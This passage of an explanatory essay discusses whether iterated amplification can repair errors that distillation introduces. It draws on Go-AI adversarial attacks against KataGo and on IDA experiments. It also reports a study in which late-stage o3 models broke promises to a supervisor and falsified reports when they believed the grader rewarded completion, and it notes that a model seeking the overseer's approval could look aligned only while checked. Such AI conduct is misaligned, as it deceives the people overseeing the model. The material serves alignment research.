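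Dai thought this second point rested partly on a misunderstanding, since early models in one version of IDA are supposed to learn corrigibility rather than the human's values. Langlois replied that the argument works just as well for corrigibility. Neither offered a measurement, and the claim that the loss grows with capability is a conjecture. But Christiano had taken the general worry seriously from the start. His announcement lists errors that "are amplified by amplification" among the obstacles that might defeat the approach.

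### Whether safe distillation can compete

Even if developers find a form of distillation safe enough for the overseer to manage, they might still lose to rivals who train without restrictions. Ofer raised this concern with Dai in a 2019 comment on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. Ofer considered distillation the hardest part of IDA and doubted that using only training people can trust would produce systems as capable as those from unrestricted training.

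When Dai asked for numbers, Ofer supposed that OpenAI, with a budget of $10 million a year, would need X years to build a general-purpose AI as fast as possible. Ofer then estimated how long OpenAI would need to build an aligned one through IDA, if distillation used only supervised learning and whatever makes it safe.

| Time needed for an aligned system | Ofer's probability that this is enough |
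|---|---|
| 1.1 times X | 3% |
| 2 times X | 5% |
| 5 times X | 10% |
| 10 times X | 30% |
| 100 times X | 60% |

These are one person's guesses, and Ofer noted that a broader definition of IDA might include more promising methods. Ofer still called amplification perhaps the most promising approach available and concluded that it would need help from governments, possibly including limits on who can buy large amounts of computing power. Dai similarly reasoned that developers who aim only for efficiency will usually get more of it than developers who also aim for safety. But Dai wondered whether to defer to more optimistic researchers such as Christiano, who joined the thread and put the chance of being fine without any coordination at about 50%. Dai welcomed the number and asked what "fine" meant, since it could mean anything from bare survival to a nearly ideal future.

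Mennen's condition could reduce the burden that worried Ofer. If the next amplification can repair the damage from distillation, developers don't have to restrict distillation to methods that never cause any, and they can use more powerful training. They would then need enough oversight to find and undo the damage in every round. Whether that is less of a burden than restricting distillation depends on how well oversight works. Dai doubted that early research would settle such questions, because a failed attempt might mean that the problem is too hard, the approach is wrong, or people tried too soon.

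Dai still had doubts about IDA in November 2025, writing that Christiano had acknowledged some of its problems and attempted solutions, "which I'm not convinced really work". The comment is in the discussion of *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (Dai, 2025), a list of neglected problems in AI risk.

Researchers have made progress on a narrower version of corrigibility, in which an AI lets people change its goals through designated channels. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) notes that earlier work had not specified any goals both corrigible in this sense and competitive with the alternatives. It presents a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible one without loss of performance, using predictions of the reward the AI would get if it could prevent updates without giving anything up. A model trained towards such a goal would have no reason to resist repair, which addresses part of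 what Christiano hoped to get from the basin. The overseer would still have to work out which repairs the model needs.

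## Evidence on whether training loops repair their own errors

Mennen claims that distillation loses something in each round and that the rest of the loop more than makes up for the loss. Experiments can test both claims. DeepMind's measurements strongly support the first. The second holds for AlphaGo Zero's general playing strength, but researchers who attacked a similar program later found serious errors that its training had never repaired.

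### How much distillation loses

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated a larger version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for 40 days. With search and 5 seconds per move, it had an Elo rating of 5,185. Without search, the same network played the move its policy gave the highest probability and was rated 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the network without search would win fewer than one in 100,000 games against the version with search.

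Late in training the network changes little from one round to the next, so retraining must lose nearly everything that search gains. If the bare network improves by 5 Elo points in a round, search adds 2,130 points and retraining loses 2,125. (Self-play allowed less search than the tournament did, so the real amounts were probably smaller.) The program still became superhuman, which is good evidence that a training loop can work despite very lossy distillation, at least for playing strength. But an Elo rating, like a win rate, is little evidence about alignment as distinct from capability.

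DeepMind also tracked how well AlphaGo Zero's value output predicted the results of games between human professionals. A network trained on human games predicted these results better, even though AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero's values may have been most accurate in the kinds of positions that arose in its own games. Some gaps in its knowledge also lasted surprisingly long. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in its training.

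### A blind spot in a superhuman program

If play reliably corrects wrong values, a superhuman program should have few badly wrong values left. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such errors in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns from self-play with tree search, much as AlphaGo Zero did.

Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. It played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights.

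The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, by getting it to end the game too early. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this completely. The researchers then trained another adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This one gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, which it then captures. It otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it.

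| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. More search helps, but KataGo still lost most games with about 2,400 times as much. The last two rates come from only 50 games each.

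KataGo's predictions show why. For most of a losing game, its predicted chance of winning was typically above 99%, and often did not fall until one move before the capture. Its evaluations of later positions in the search had the same error as those of earlier ones, so averaging over them helped very little.

Finished games should eventually have exposed the error if it occurred in them, but in self-play both sides have the same blind spot and neither can set up the attack that exploits it. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. People have also used the attack against several other strong programs. Wang and colleagues cite separate work by Timbers and colleagues, who beat a replica of AlphaZero in 65% of games when the replica used 800 simulations per move.

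Game results can also mislead training. The rules always determine the winner correctly, but the network chooses the moves for both sides, so a player can win from a lost position because the opponent blunders. Training then raises the network's estimate of that position's value when it should lower it. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) checked for this in games where a computer can work out the correct value of each position. It found cases where the player to move won from a theoretically lost position in self-play, and it warns that early errors can corrupt later training data. An extra training signal helped greatly where it matched the principle behind perfect play, but it did not always reduce the number of misleading wins.

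### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 simulations with a slightly different version of the attack.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence again after more training, along with two others. One was a nine-round arms race. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary until KataGo stopped improving, and the adversary then trained against the new KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

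| Defence | Against earlier attacks | Against a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | Never lost to the original adversary | Lost 56% of games at 65,536 simulations |
| Nine-round arms race | Lost a few per cent of games | Lost 42% at 65,536 simulations |
| Transformer network | Lost 2.5% at 512 simulations | Lost 78% at 65,536 simulations |

The arms race comes closest to what Mennen wants from IDA, since each round includes a deliberate search for damage and then a repair. It made attacks harder. One new adversary beat the final program in 81% of games at 512 simulations, but in only 4% at 4,096. But the program mostly learned to resist the rings it had already seen. A human would find the new rings only subtly different and no harder to defend against. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence, which suggests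 that an overseer in IDA might spend far more effort on finding faults than on fixing them.

Because the transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in self-play itself. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strengths and habits is unlikely to explore the strategies that would expose its weaknesses. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or finding attacks with less compute so that the program can learn from many more of them.

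The type of network may still matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined transformer layers with the usual convolutional ones and reported better handling of both ring patterns and ladders. This is encouraging, but KataGo's first repair also worked well on familiar patterns, and only a newly trained adversary exposed its limits.

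### Misalignment or incapability?

KataGo's losses to the ring attack look mostly like a lack of capability. On Mennen's definition, KataGo still counts as aligned because it is best modelled as trying to win, even in most of the games it loses this way. Like a player with a false belief about Go, it plays as if it were far ahead, sharply lowers its estimate of its chances once the threat is obvious, and learns to avoid a particular trap after practising against it.

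But Mennen also considers a search somewhat misaligned when it steers towards bad positions that the network overrates. KataGo helps build the ring that loses it the game, so in this sense it is somewhat misaligned in a small class of positions and well aligned elsewhere.

The early-passing trick is harder to classify. KataGo had trained under computer rules in which an area doesn't count for a player while enemy stones remain inside it. Human players normally agree to remove stones that can't survive. KataGo passed while such stones were still on the board, which would have been reasonable under the human custom but lost the game under the computer rules. Someone could call this a blunder, or say that KataGo was trying to win a slightly different game from the one its trainers had specified.

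Mennen's argument depends more on the failure to repair the errors than on what they are called. Self-play left a whole class of KataGo's wrong value estimates uncorrected, and the program's win rate in ordinary games did not reveal them. Such damage belongs to the hidden part of the earlier repair arithmetic.

### The first experiments with IDA

The 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues tested a loop without a game result to learn from. Besides finding distances in a network, the model had to:

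- follow an item through repeated applications of the same shuffle;
- work out the value of a variable from a chain of definitions;
- add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern;
- find the root of the tree that contains a given point.

The hand-written program that replaced the human answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task about how to break up questions and combine answers.

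Training succeeded even though both steps of the loop lost accuracy. In the shuffle task, where the researchers measured this, the model was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at a given difficulty level than the model was one level below, because it needed several correct answers from the model at once.

In the distance task, the hand-written program also checked the model's work. To find the first step on the shortest route between two points, it took one candidate from the model and a second that was either from the model or a randomly chosen neighbouring point. It rejected any candidate not directly connected to the starting point. If both passed, it used the model's distance estimates to choose the one closer to the destination. The next model therefore learned from an answer that was often better than the current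 model's own.

This is evidence that amplification can repair errors without an outside score. But the overseer had advantages that a person would lack. It followed fixed rules that no answer could corrupt, and the basic facts it looked up, such as whether two points were connected, were always correct. The puzzles also involved no user whose wishes the model could misunderstand or ignore. Any wrong answer was therefore a failure of capability, so the experiments could not show whether amplification repairs failures of alignment.

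Christiano and colleagues also used the gentler form of distillation, training the model to imitate the amplified system's answers. They suspected that many important applications would instead need reinforcement learning, with a reward function learned from the amplified system. That would bring back some of the danger in Cotra's trade-off, because the model would learn whatever earns a high score.

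### What language models add

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how such training affects a model's aims. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which was meant to improve capability and included no safety training. They asked whether a model does what its developers want or what it expects to be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. The two usually coincide, so ordinary tests can't show which one the model is following.

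The researchers used invented documents to separate what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leadership wants. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and the leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that required a certain editing tool, but the models had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

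| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

So the late model's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. The team also ran tests on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. Later versions again sided more with the grader, while their choices between users, leadership and an invented European law changed much less. The trend was strong in some of these tests and weak or uncertain in others.

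Unlike IDA, this run had no human working with copies of the model and no step meant to repair alignment, so it can't show that an amplified overseer would fail. It does show that further rounds of training against an outside standard can increase a model's attachment to the standard itself. That would be harmless in Go, where winning is both the score and the aim, but in IDA a model that had learned to seek the overseer's approval could look aligned whenever the overseer was checking. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may then change only the model's beliefs about what earns reward, not its underlying preferences.

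Distillation by imitation has a different problem, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiment. Researchers instruct one language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, the student, trains on those numbers, which contain no reference to cats. The student sometimes picks up the obsession anyway, and may start an answer with "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a smaller open model.

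The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works. If the explanation is right, developers might avoid the problem by training all the weights.

The experiment covers only one round of distillation, from a teacher with a harmless quirk that no human was trying to remove. In Mennen's picture, distillation does harm by copying the amplified system imperfectly. The experiment adds another possible problem, because the student copied more than anyone intended. An overseer in IDA who inspected only the training examples could miss this kind of flaw, however carefully they read them. Asking the student about its favourite animal would reveal its obsession with cats, but the overseer would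 have to think of asking that.
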